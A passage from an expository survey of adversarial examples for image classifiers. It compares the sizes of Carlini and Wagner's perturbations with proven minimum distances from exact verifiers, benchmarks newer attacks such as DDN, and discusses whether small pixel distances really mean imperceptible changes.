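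Newer attacks find changes of about the same size. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) tested its method on the same network design and reported median untargeted changes of 7 pixels, 1.41 in L2 distance and 0.134 in L∞ distance. The 2016 pixel counts left the most room for improvement, and *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reduced them by up to 17% on MNIST.

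Changing the network can affect the result much more than changing the attack. On the ordinary MNIST network in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), the average distance was only 1.01 for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and 1.13 for DeepFool. The figure of 1.36 is therefore specific to one network design.

### From distances to grey levels

An L2 distance of 1.76, divided by 28 (the square root of the number of pixels), gives a root-mean-square change of about 0.063 per pixel, or 16 of the 255 steps between black and white. The change is about 12 steps in the best case and 24 in the worst.

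The same conversion makes the three datasets comparable. A colour image has three values per pixel, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an ImageNet image has 268,203 at the size Carlini and Wagner used. The table gives the average-case results.

| Dataset | Mean L2 distance | Root-mean-square change, in levels | Mean L∞ distance | Largest change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 16 | 0.16 | 41 |
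| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 1.5 |

Raw L2 distances can mislead when images differ in size. The ImageNet distance is nearly three times the CIFAR-10 distance, but the root-mean-square change per value is only a third as large. Changing about a fifth of an ImageNet image's values by one level would produce the ImageNet figure.

The claim that the changes are invisible is therefore hardest to defend on MNIST, of the three datasets. Its digits needed about ten times as much change per value as the CIFAR-10 pictures. In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner attributed this gap to the difficulty of the CIFAR-10 task, which makes its classifiers easier to fool. They also noted that the edges of MNIST images are almost always black. The top two rows are entirely black in 99.9% of images, yet attacks often turn some of the edge pixels grey. Black edges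 lack the texture that might hide a faint speck in a photograph.

The root-mean-square figure also hides how unevenly the L2 attack spreads its changes. Chen and colleagues recorded the largest change to any pixel as well as the sum of all the absolute changes. For a random target, the largest change averaged 0.51, or about 131 levels, which is half the range from black to white. The changes added up to 22.5. If k pixels all changed equally, this sum and an L2 distance of 1.97 would require

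k = (22.5 / 1.97)² ≈ 130

pixels, each changing by about 0.17, or 44 levels. The typical perturbation is thus closer to a marked change in a sixth of the image than to a faint haze over all of it.

The L∞ attack instead limits the largest change in any pixel to 41 levels on average, but it may change every pixel by that much. If it did, the L2 distance would be 28 × 0.16, or about 4.5.

### Changing only the lowest bit

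Carlini and Wagner's most striking result was against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They reported that they could give an image any label they wanted by flipping only the last of the eight binary digits in each colour value they changed. Each flip changes the value by a single level, and they called the change to the image impossible to detect visually.

Carlini and Wagner's averages support the weaker claim that changing pixel values by one level was typically enough to cause some mistake, but often not enough to cause a particular one. One level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, which matches the mean L∞ distance of 0.004 for untargeted attacks. The mean was 0.006, or about 1.5 levels, for a random target and 0.01, or about 2.5 levels, for the hardest of 100 sampled targets. Since a stored value can only change by whole levels, many of the targeted attacks must have changed some values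 by at least two.

### What the authors saw

Carlini and Wagner took the first test image of each digit and printed the result of turning it into each of the other nine, which made 90 altered images for each attack. They described the images as follows:

- **L2:** Almost all were visually indistinguishable from the originals. A 7 that the network read as a 6 was one of the few exceptions.
- **L∞:** Most of the differences were not noticeable, but a few were. The 7 turned into a 6 was again the worst.
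- **L0:** The changes were noticeable, and the 7 turned into a 6 was perhaps the worst here too.

They found no visible difference in any of the CIFAR-10 images from the L2 and L∞ attacks.

These judgements come from the authors' inspection. The paper reports no study with viewers and does not say at what size or for how long anyone looked at the images. The 90 images for each attack come from only ten originals, so they show the range of targets better than the range of handwriting. The descriptions are still useful because they include failures and because the authors saw changes on MNIST that they did not see on CIFAR-10, which agrees with the measurements.

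In 2017, Carlini and Wagner came closer to stating the distance at which changes become visible. When one defence raised the mean L2 distance on MNIST to 3.81, or about 35 grey levels per pixel, they wrote that people could begin to notice the changes. But they described the examples that defeated another defence, with a mean distance of 3.68 on MNIST, as often indistinguishable from the originals, especially on CIFAR-10. The two means are too close together to establish a threshold.

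### Starting from a blank image

An attack can also start from an image with no digit. Papernot and colleagues had run JSMA on an all-black image, once for each target digit. They clearly recognised the target in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5, and took this as a sign that their method found the pixels that matter for each digit.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with all three of their attacks and could not recognise any of the digits. They also ran it starting from an all-white image. The network already labelled the black image a 1 and the white image an 8, so those two targets required no change. These results are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a blank image has no correct digit.

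The outcomes most likely differ because JSMA changes the image more. It turns whole pixels white and uses more of them, so its marks are more likely to form a recognisable stroke. A search that finds smaller changes stops as soon as the target's logit is the highest, and on this network that happened well before anything like a digit appeared. However, the experiment tests only whether people can recognise the target, so it doesn't show whether they can see the change. A few grey marks on a black square may be easy to see without looking like any digit.

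## How close the attack comes to the true minimum

When Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeds, it proves only that an adversarial example exists at the distance of the one it found. Gradient descent checks only the images along its path, so it can miss a closer adversarial example, as it did on the two-pixel classifier with a bent boundary.

Finding the true minimum requires a proof that the classifier gives every closer image the same label as the original. There are too many of these images to check one by one, so the proof has to cover them all at once. Even if each pixel of an MNIST digit could only stay as it is or move by one grey level, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 237 digits.

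### Turning the question into constraints

Networks built from ReLUs allow such proofs. A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so fixing the state of every ReLU turns the network into a linear function. Linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, can then exactly find the nearest adversarial example for that combination of states. However, a network with 72 ReLUs has 2⁷² combinations, about 5 × 10²¹.

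Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a verifier called Reluplex, which can usually avoid trying them all. For an image x, a target digit t and an L∞ distance d, the verifier looks for an altered image that meets four conditions:

- Every pixel is within d of its original value and between 0 and 1.
- The input to each unit is the correct weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant.
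- The output of each hidden unit is its input or zero, whichever is larger.
- The logit for t is at least as high as every other logit.

The softmax function can be left out because it does not change which digit ranks highest. Reluplex either returns an image that meets all the conditions or proves that there is none. As Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conv-Reluplex*, Reluplex first solves the linear conditions while allowing the inputs and outputs of the ReLUs to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies step by step. If repairs are not enough, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU active and one with it inactive.

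A binary search turns these yes-or-no answers into a distance. Carlini and colleagues first ran Carlini and Wagner's attack. If it found an example at 0.042, the minimum lies between 0 and 0.042, and Reluplex tests 0.021. If Reluplex proves no example exists within that distance, the minimum lies between 0.021 and 0.042, and the next test is at 0.0315. If it finds one, the upper limit drops instead. The search ends when the two limits are less than 0.001 apart, about a quarter of a grey level, which takes six tests here.

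Carlini and colleagues also measured L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Reluplex had no absolute-value function, so they built one from a ReLU using the identity |u| = ReLU(2u) − u. This adds 784 ReLUs to the problem, one per pixel. L1 distances are also larger, so the search needs more tests to reach the same precision.

### How far the attack was from the minimum

The verifier could handle only a small network, so Carlini and colleagues trained one with three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights. It classified 97% of digits correctly. They tried all nine wrong digits as targets for each of ten test images, which made 90 cases for each distance. They then repeated the experiment on a network of the same design trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust.

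Many of the searches ran out of time, and the table covers only those that finished. The last column averages the improvements in the individual cases, so it differs from the improvement calculated from the two means.

| Network | Distance | Cases finished | Attack's mean | Proven minimum, mean | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
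| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In the 38 cases that finished on the ordinary network, the attack's mean L∞ distance was 0.004 above the proven minimum, or about one grey level. These were the easier cases, though. The mean over all 90 cases was 0.063, so the 52 unfinished ones must have averaged about 0.078, nearly twice the distance in the finished ones. The result for the adversarially trained network is better evidence, because nine-tenths of its cases finished and the gap was the same. Only six L1 cases finished on the ordinary network, which is too few to say much, and Carlini and colleagues drew no conclusion from them.

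Many misses were much larger than the average, with the nearest adversarial example 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. These large misses tended to occur together. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the proven examples were between 21% and 47% closer, depending on the target. The attack's average over many images is therefore much more reliable than its distance for any one image.

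Carlini and colleagues traced the misses to local minima. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example. When they first moved the image a short way towards that example, gradient descent found it. An attacker cannot do this without already knowing the nearest example, and taking random steps first did not help much.

The experiment doesn't show how large the gap is for L2, the distance for which Carlini and Wagner designed their main attack. Reluplex works with linear constraints, but a limit on L2 distance is quadratic, so Carlini and colleagues adapted the attack's objective to L∞ and L1. Their network was also much easier to fool than the 2016 convolutional network, on which the mean L∞ distance for a random target was 0.16.

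### What the proofs showed about adversarial training

A defence may seem to work only because it stops current attacks from finding adversarial examples that still exist. Proven minimum distances can rule this out. On the 35 L∞ cases that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. (The paper calls this a 423% improvement, but 423% is the ratio of the two means, and the increase is 323%.) The mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of about 4.3, so the attack alone would have led to nearly the same conclusion.

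In these 35 cases, no future attack can find an adversarial example closer than the proven minimum, to within the search's tolerance of 0.001. Adversarial training did not always help, and in seven of the cases the nearest adversarial example was closer on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, by an average of 12.8%. All the cases come from ten images and one small network design, so it is unclear from them how much the same training would help a larger network.

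### Faster exact verification

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, found exact minimum distances on small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues gave a ReLU a variable a that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Suppose the input u of a ReLU is known to lie between −2 and 3. Four inequalities then describe its output v:

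v ≥ 0, v ≥ u, v ≤ 3a, v ≤ u + 2(1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third constraints force v to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force v to equal u. The solver can therefore treat the whole network as linear, apart from the choice of 0 or 1 for each ReLU.

Most of the speed comes from avoiding these choices. If a ReLU's input stays positive for every image within the allowed distance, or stays negative for all of them, its state is fixed and it needs no variable. Tjeng and colleagues first calculated rough limits on each ReLU's input, then refined them only where the state was still uncertain. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 remained uncertain when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. Checking an image took 3.5 seconds on average.

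That network had been trained to make such proofs easy. An adversarially trained network of the same design had 546 uncertain ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. The number of uncertain ReLUs may also explain why Reluplex finished more often on Carlini and colleagues' adversarially trained network than on their ordinary one. To explain this, they counted the ReLUs that changed state between the original image and the adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the two networks. But they did not count all the ReLUs that could change state anywhere in the region, which a verifier has to handle.

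Exact verification also showed how many adversarial examples a gradient attack can miss. Tjeng and colleagues tested four networks of the same design, each trained to resist perturbations up to a different L∞ distance, on all 10,000 MNIST test images. They compared the exact results with those of PGD, the fixed-budget attack that Carlini later said he preferred. The error rates include images that the network misclassified without any attack. The last column excludes these images and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images on which PGD failed.

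| Allowed L∞ change | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD usually failed on images whose nearest adversarial example was only just within the allowed distance. Tjeng and colleagues suggested that few starting points lead gradient descent to such an example. They warned that a network could therefore look robust to PGD if most of its adversarial examples lay just inside the limit.

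Methods that take less computation and prove only a lower bound were much less precise. On the small MNIST networks, the best of these bounds was less than half the true minimum L∞ distance. Mixed-integer methods can also handle L2, but the objective becomes quadratic and requires a different type of solver. Tjeng and colleagues did not use their verifier to test Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

More recently, Xu and colleagues extended Reluplex to convolutional networks, but they measured changes in features rather than pixels. They apply the verifier only to the final, fully connected part of an MNIST network, which takes as input the features that the earlier layers extract. For one image of a 6, Reluplex proved that changing each feature by up to 0.2 could not alter the label, but it found a change within 0.3 that produced a 5. The framework then works backwards from the altered features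 to an image. If many images fit, it selects one by total brightness, so the result may not be the closest to the original.

### Decoupled Direction and Norm

Where exact methods are too slow, researchers can still lower the upper bound with a better attack. Rony and colleagues' attack, which does without the constant c, is called Decoupled Direction and Norm, or DDN. It starts with a perturbation length of 1 and repeats five operations:

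1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image and rescale it to a chosen step size.
2. Add this step to the perturbation, which turns it towards a wrong label.
3. Reduce the allowed length by 5% if the current image is already adversarial, or increase it by 5% if it is not.
4. Rescale the perturbation to the new length.
5. Clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and round them to whole grey levels.

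The step size falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, and the attack returns the closest adversarial image it has produced. Rony and colleagues chose to change the perturbation's size by 5% per step so that 100 steps could shrink it from 1 to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that an image file can store.

On the two-pixel classifier with a straight boundary 0.4 away, the perturbation points in the right direction from the first step, and only its length has to change. Without rounding, the length falls below 0.4 after 20 steps. The attack then alternates between lengthening and shortening the perturbation. A 5% increase followed by a 5% decrease multiplies the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each pair of steps brings the adversarial image slightly closer to the original. After about 50 steps, the closest adversarial image found is at a distance of 0.401.

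DDN can still get stuck in a local minimum. On the classifier with the bent boundary, the gradient at the original image points along the first pixel and keeps pointing that way, so DDN also ends at a distance of 0.5.

Rony and colleagues compared the two attacks on the first 1,000 MNIST test images, using Carlini and Wagner's network design. The times are totals for all 1,000 images on one graphics card.

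| Untargeted attack | Gradients per image | Mean L2 distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, full search | 54,007 | 1.396 | 857 s |
| Carlini and Wagner, 4 values of c, 25 steps each | 100 | 1.738 | 1.7 s |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 1.456 | 1.5 s |
| DDN, 300 steps | 300 | 1.436 | 4.5 s |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1.424 | 14.9 s |

With 100 steps, DDN came within 5% of the distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack while computing about 1/540 as many gradients. In targeted attacks, 1,000 steps of DDN practically matched Carlini and Wagner's full search, with a mean distance of 1.951 against 1.948 over all nine wrong digits and 2.535 against 2.537 for the hardest digit. When limited to only 100 steps and a single value of c, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the hardest digit for only 31.7% of images.

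Rony and colleagues also recorded the smallest distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack, DDN or DeepFool found for each image. They did this for the ordinary network, an adversarially trained network from Aleksander Madry's group, and a network they had trained themselves on DDN's examples.

| Network | Carlini and Wagner | DDN, 1,000 steps | Best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.396 | 1.424 | 1.378 |
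| Madry group's | 2.081 | 1.844 | 1.692 |
| Trained with DDN | 2.518 | 2.487 | 2.450 |

Carlini and Wagner's mean distortion was 1.3% above the best of the three attacks on the ordinary network and 23% above it on the Madry group's network. The true gaps may be larger, because the best of three attacks is itself only an upper bound on the minimum. Still, these figures suggest that the L2 attack comes close to the minimum on undefended digit classifiers and can end up well above it on defended ones.

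### Following the boundary from the other side

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) found much closer examples on the Madry group's network by starting from an image that the network already mislabels. The attack takes the nearest such image in the dataset and searches along the straight line between it and the original until it reaches the decision boundary. It then follows the boundary towards the original.

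At each step, the attack uses the gradient of the difference between two logits to approximate the boundary as flat. It then moves the image as close to the original as it can while staying on this flat boundary, keeping every pixel valid and not exceeding a maximum step length. Since the image is always near the boundary, the attack needs no constant to balance distance against misclassification. Brendel and colleagues also argued that gradients are most likely to be reliable near the boundary.

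On the bent two-pixel boundary, the attack's result depends on where it starts. If it starts from an all-black image, the straight line to the original crosses the boundary close to the point nearest the original, and the attack then moves along the boundary to the true minimum of 0.4. If it starts with only the first pixel black, it reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.5 and gets stuck there, as the other attacks did.

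Brendel and colleagues tried up to 96 settings of Carlini and Wagner's attack to make the comparison fair. These are the median L2 distances for untargeted attacks on three defended MNIST networks:

| Network | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | Brendel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry group's | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| Trained for provable robustness | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

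The Madry group's network seems almost three times as robust to L2 changes under Carlini and Wagner's attack as it does under the newer attack. On the distilled network, all three attacks give nearly the same result. The older attack's results also depend heavily on how researchers run it. Rony and colleagues had obtained a median of 2.11 with it on the Madry group's network, well below 3.24.

### Where the attack ranks now

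Papers that introduce an attack usually report a comparison that favours it, often because the competing methods had different settings or less computing time. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks but none for MNIST, so their ranking of the attacks is only indirect evidence about digit classifiers.

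For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest distance found by any attack as the reference. They then plotted how each attack lowered the network's robust accuracy as the allowed distance grew, and compared the area under its curve with the area under the reference curve:

score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the distance at which the reference brings accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas for the attack and the reference. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the reference on every image.

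The score falls quickly as distances grow. Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the reference distances are 0.2 and 0.4. An attack that finds distances of 0.3 and 0.4 has an area of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the reference. With ε₀ at 0.4, the attack's score is 0.05/0.10, or 50%, although its average distance is 17% above the reference.

DDN ranked first for L2 on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it scored 92.9%, the same as APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), listed both among the few attacks that consistently outperformed the rest.

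Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack ranked ninth of 15 L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, counting only the best implementation of each. Its average score over the five networks was about 82%. It did well on the undefended network, scoring 96.0% to DDN's 98.0%. It fell furthest behind on a network trained for provable robustness, where its best version scored 60.3% and DDN scored 88.7%. Their L∞ attack did worse, scoring 62.5% and finishing among the bottom five.

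The limit of 2,000 passes disadvantages the L2 attack, which computed up to 200,000 gradients per image and target in the original experiments. Cinà and colleagues had to shorten both its runs and its search for c. The ranking therefore shows how well the attack performs with few passes, and is weaker evidence of what it can find with unlimited time.

The choice of software also made a large difference. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, five libraries' versions of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack scored between 44.8% and 95.2%. A weak result may come from the implementation rather than the method. The published version of *AttackBench* (2025) recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, so that the defences do not appear more robust than they are.

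## What it means for a change to be imperceptible

An attack could alter every image by the smallest possible distance and still leave plainly visible marks. Papers on adversarial examples often treat a small distance and an imperceptible change as the same thing. Many also assume that an altered image looks normal and that people still read it correctly, though each of these is a separate claim.

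### Four criteria

Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 7. The change might count as slight in four ways:

- **Small distance:** the L0, L2 or L∞ distance between the two images is below some limit.
- **Indistinguishable:** a viewer who sees the two images side by side cannot tell them apart.
- **Unsuspicious:** a viewer who sees only the altered image notices nothing odd about it.
- **Label-preserving:** people still read the altered image as a 7.

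Anyone can calculate the distance, but the other criteria depend on people. Strictly, a change is imperceptible if people cannot tell the two images apart, so the word means little without specified viewing conditions. Suppose an attacker raises ten background pixels from black to grey level 40, close to the average L∞ distance that Carlini and Wagner found on MNIST. A standard monitor emits about 2% as much light for that grey as for full white. A viewer in a dark room might spot the specks at once, while someone looking at a sunlit screen might never see them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) add that perceptibility depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

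The table compares the specks with three other changes. The last three columns are plausible judgements, not measurements, for a careful viewer with a good screen in a dim room.

| Change to a 7 | L2 distance | Indistinguishable? | Unsuspicious? | Still a 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten background pixels raised to level 40 | 0.5 | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Whole digit shifted by one pixel | About 4.5 | Only at a glance | Yes | Yes |
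| Every pixel brightened by 0.1 | Up to 2.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 300 background pixels raised to mid-grey | 8.7 | No | No | Yes |

The figure for the shift comes from a simplified digit, a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall with brightness 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5 across its width. Moving it sideways by one pixel changes four pixels in each row by 0.5, so the L2 distance is √(20 × 4 × 0.25), or about 4.5. That is two and a half times the average distance of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, although the shifted digit looks ordinary. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) plotted the L2 and L∞ distances for shifts of a real MNIST digit and likewise found that small shifts produced large distances, though the digit remained the same number.

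The brightening has a small L∞ distance of 0.1, but its L2 distance can reach 2.8, well above the average for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The brightened image has a visibly greyer background when placed beside the original, though it could be an ordinary scan when seen alone.

An altered image can also be unsuspicious without preserving the label. If the attacker replaces the 7 with a neatly written 1, nobody who sees only the result will suspect anything, but it is no longer a 7. Of the three human criteria, only indistinguishability reliably implies the other two. If viewers cannot tell the altered image from the original, it looks no odder than the original, and they have no visible reason to read it differently.

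### The argument behind the usual practice

Researchers rarely ask people to read an altered digit before they count the network's answer as an error. They rely instead on an argument that usually goes unstated:

1. The altered image is a small distance from the original.
2. If the distance is small, people cannot see the change.
3. If people cannot see the change, the correct label stays the same.
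4. The network labelled the original correctly and gives the altered image a different label.
5. Therefore the network is wrong about the altered image.

Attacking 1,000 digits with nine targets each produces 9,000 altered images. By this argument, each one keeps the correct label of its original, so no one has to label them by hand. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation, because the label of a known image spreads to every image near it.

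The argument is valid, but it does not need to refer to what people can see. The network is wrong whenever its answer has changed and the correct label has not. If it reads a visibly noisy but legible 7 as a 2, it is still wrong. The second and third steps could therefore be replaced by a single, weaker premise that if the distance is small, the correct label stays the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) states the assumption in this form, without mentioning visibility.

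Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, sets out the two approaches as rival definitions. Let f(x) be the network's label for an image x, and g(x) the correct label. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example under the usual definition if

D(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ g(x)

where D is a distance and ε a limit set in advance. Borji's alternative drops the distance and requires only

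g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x)

This version also covers shifts, rotations and blurring, as long as the correct label stays the same. Borji writes that it includes everything the usual definition covers. That is true only if every change smaller than ε preserves the label. This premise is disputed, and experiments in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) show that it can be false on MNIST.

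The usual definition also leaves out many errors that matter. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated digits by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels in each direction. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the network as wrong if it misclassified any of them. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 99% to 26%. Most people would read a 7 tilted by 30 degrees as a 7, but the tilt changes far too many pixels to count as a small change under the usual definition.

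### Where the premises hold and fail

The premise that a small distance means an unseen change holds for the very smallest changes. If an attacker changes each pixel by less than half a grey level, saving the image rounds the change away, so it can't fool a network that reads the saved file. For larger changes, Engstrom and colleagues note that images look alike if they are close enough, but that images can also look alike without being close. The premise gives no way to work out how close two images must be to look alike.

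Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack altered few pixels, but the changes were noticeable, so a small distortion is not always imperceptible. They still counted those images as successful attacks, so their conclusion depended on people being able to read the digits, whether or not the changes were visible.

The three distances also leave out information that a viewer would use. They depend only on the sizes of the changes, so moving the same changes to different pixels would not affect them. Forty grey pixels scattered over the background might look like dust, but the same forty in a row would look like a pen stroke. The distances don't depend on the original image either, though its texture may hide a speck. Borji adds that they weight all pixels equally, while people rely heavily on edges to recognise objects.

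Gilmer and colleagues reprint pictures from research on image quality that are all at the same L2 distance from one reference photograph, yet some look far more different from it than others. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness under such distances may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look similar.

If people cannot see a change to a handwritten digit, then almost by definition the change does not affect the digit's correct label. The label of an original MNIST image records what somebody wrote. Nobody wrote the altered version, so the natural standard for its correct label is how people read it, and people who cannot see a difference between the two images will not consistently read them differently.

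An imperceptible change can alter a digit's correct label only if the digit was already ambiguous. If a series of images turned a 7 into a 1 in steps too small to see, most people would read the first image as a 7 and the last as a 1, so the majority reading would have to switch at some step, even though nobody could see the change. An imperceptible change can also alter the correct answer in tasks that people can't judge by eye. For example, if the task were to say whether an image's average brightness exceeds a certain value, an invisible change could move the brightness past that value.

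The argument needs only the premise that an image a small distance from the original keeps the same label. This is more plausible than the claim about visibility, since people can read digits through a good deal of noise. But it has the same weakness, because the distance doesn't depend on where the changes fall. Changing a few pixels can close the gap at the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9, while changing the same number in a corner would still leave a recognizable 4. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the distance limit and the particular digit.

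### What Carlini and Wagner claimed

Carlini and Wagner wrote that earlier work suggests the three distances are "reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance". They referred readers for details to a later section, which explains which distances earlier researchers had used or recommended for adversarial examples but cites no experiment with viewers. They conceded that none of the three was perfect, declined to say which was best, and left building a better one to future research.

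Carlini and Wagner used the three distances mainly for practical reasons. Most existing attacks used one of them, and the designers of defensive distillation had claimed that it was secure under two of them. An attack that used the same distances would test the defence fairly, regardless of how well they matched human sight.

Carlini and Wagner made similarity part of their definition of an adversarial example. In a footnote, they excluded "hidden voice commands" because these are not similar to any original input. Hidden voice commands are recordings that a speech recogniser acts on but that do not sound like speech to people.

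Researchers have since tried other measures. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) used the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two images, to limit how much they changed MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They reported that their altered images had better visual quality than those from an existing attack, with a similar or higher success rate. Another measure, LPIPS, compares a neural network's internal activity for two images, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS as a substitute for true perceptual distance, which nobody can compute efficiently.

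A similarity measure built from a neural network may itself be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes can often reverse such a measure's ranking of which of two images is closer to a third. Older measures have problems too. A behavioural experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that neither pixel distances nor structural similarity matched the smallest changes people notice. In 2022, Carlini wrote that the field still had not done well at finding better distance measures, and that the 2016 paper could have done more to encourage the search.

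### Definitions that leave out visibility

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. They wanted to know whether such images could also mislead people. Under that definition none could, because a change that alters what people see in an image is perceptible. They chose changes large enough for people to notice but too small, in their judgement, to alter what someone with unlimited time would call the object.

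They also acknowledged that they had to assume their changes were too small to make a photograph's original label wrong. An altered photograph no longer shows a real scene, so its true class is hard to determine, and they used the label that people had given the original.

The current US government definition does not require invisibility either. In the glossary of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, with no condition on distance or visibility. The word "misclassify" partly implies that the change must preserve the label, because if an attacker turned a 7 into a perfect 1, a network that classified it as a 1 would be correct.

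The main text of the taxonomy is less consistent. It says that these attacks often remain imperceptible, which allows for exceptions. But it also says that changes in computer vision need to be small enough that a person still recognises the image correctly. This conflates being imperceptible with leaving the image recognisable, since people can recognise a digit after a large and obvious change.

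### Whether attackers need an unseen change

Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether invisibility matters to security. They found that well over fifty papers on defences against small changes used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only within a fixed distance. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see, but found no convincing example.

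To describe more realistic attackers, they proposed five sets of rules:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker must start from a given input and make a change that people cannot detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker may change the given input visibly but must keep its content.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks real to a person.
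- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything that carries a required message or function, such as an advertisement or a working virus.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything.

None of these rules involves distance, and in three of them there may be no original image to measure it from. A spammer who sends an image, for example, can design the whole picture from scratch. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match must keep it watchable, but viewers will accept cropping or a picture filmed from a television screen.

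This analysis weakens several familiar examples in the literature. Papernot and colleagues suggested that a forger could alter a cheque so that a neural network read a larger amount. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a bank employee who later compared the cheque with the transaction would see the discrepancy, so an ordinary forgery that also fools people might work better. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

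An attacker may not need to alter the input. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images and hopes the network misclassifies one. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network misclassified 0.5% of test digits, so this attack would succeed about once in 200 attempts. A defence that makes a network less accurate on ordinary images makes this attack succeed more often.

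Gilmer and colleagues also tested an MNIST network that Madry's group had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered only the background, which they defined as every pixel more than two steps from any pixel brighter than 0.7. The changes were obvious but left the digits readable, and the attack fooled the network on every image. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, typically after six attempts, and required no access to the network's weights.

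Evidence from real attacks supports this. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites, which had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them and found that the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. The face-recognition company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or showing videos of someone else.

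Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety may still help an attacker, because a less noticeable attack might go undetected for longer or be easier to deny. But an attacker who cannot find an imperceptible change can usually use a visible one or start from a different image.

### Reasons to study small changes anyway

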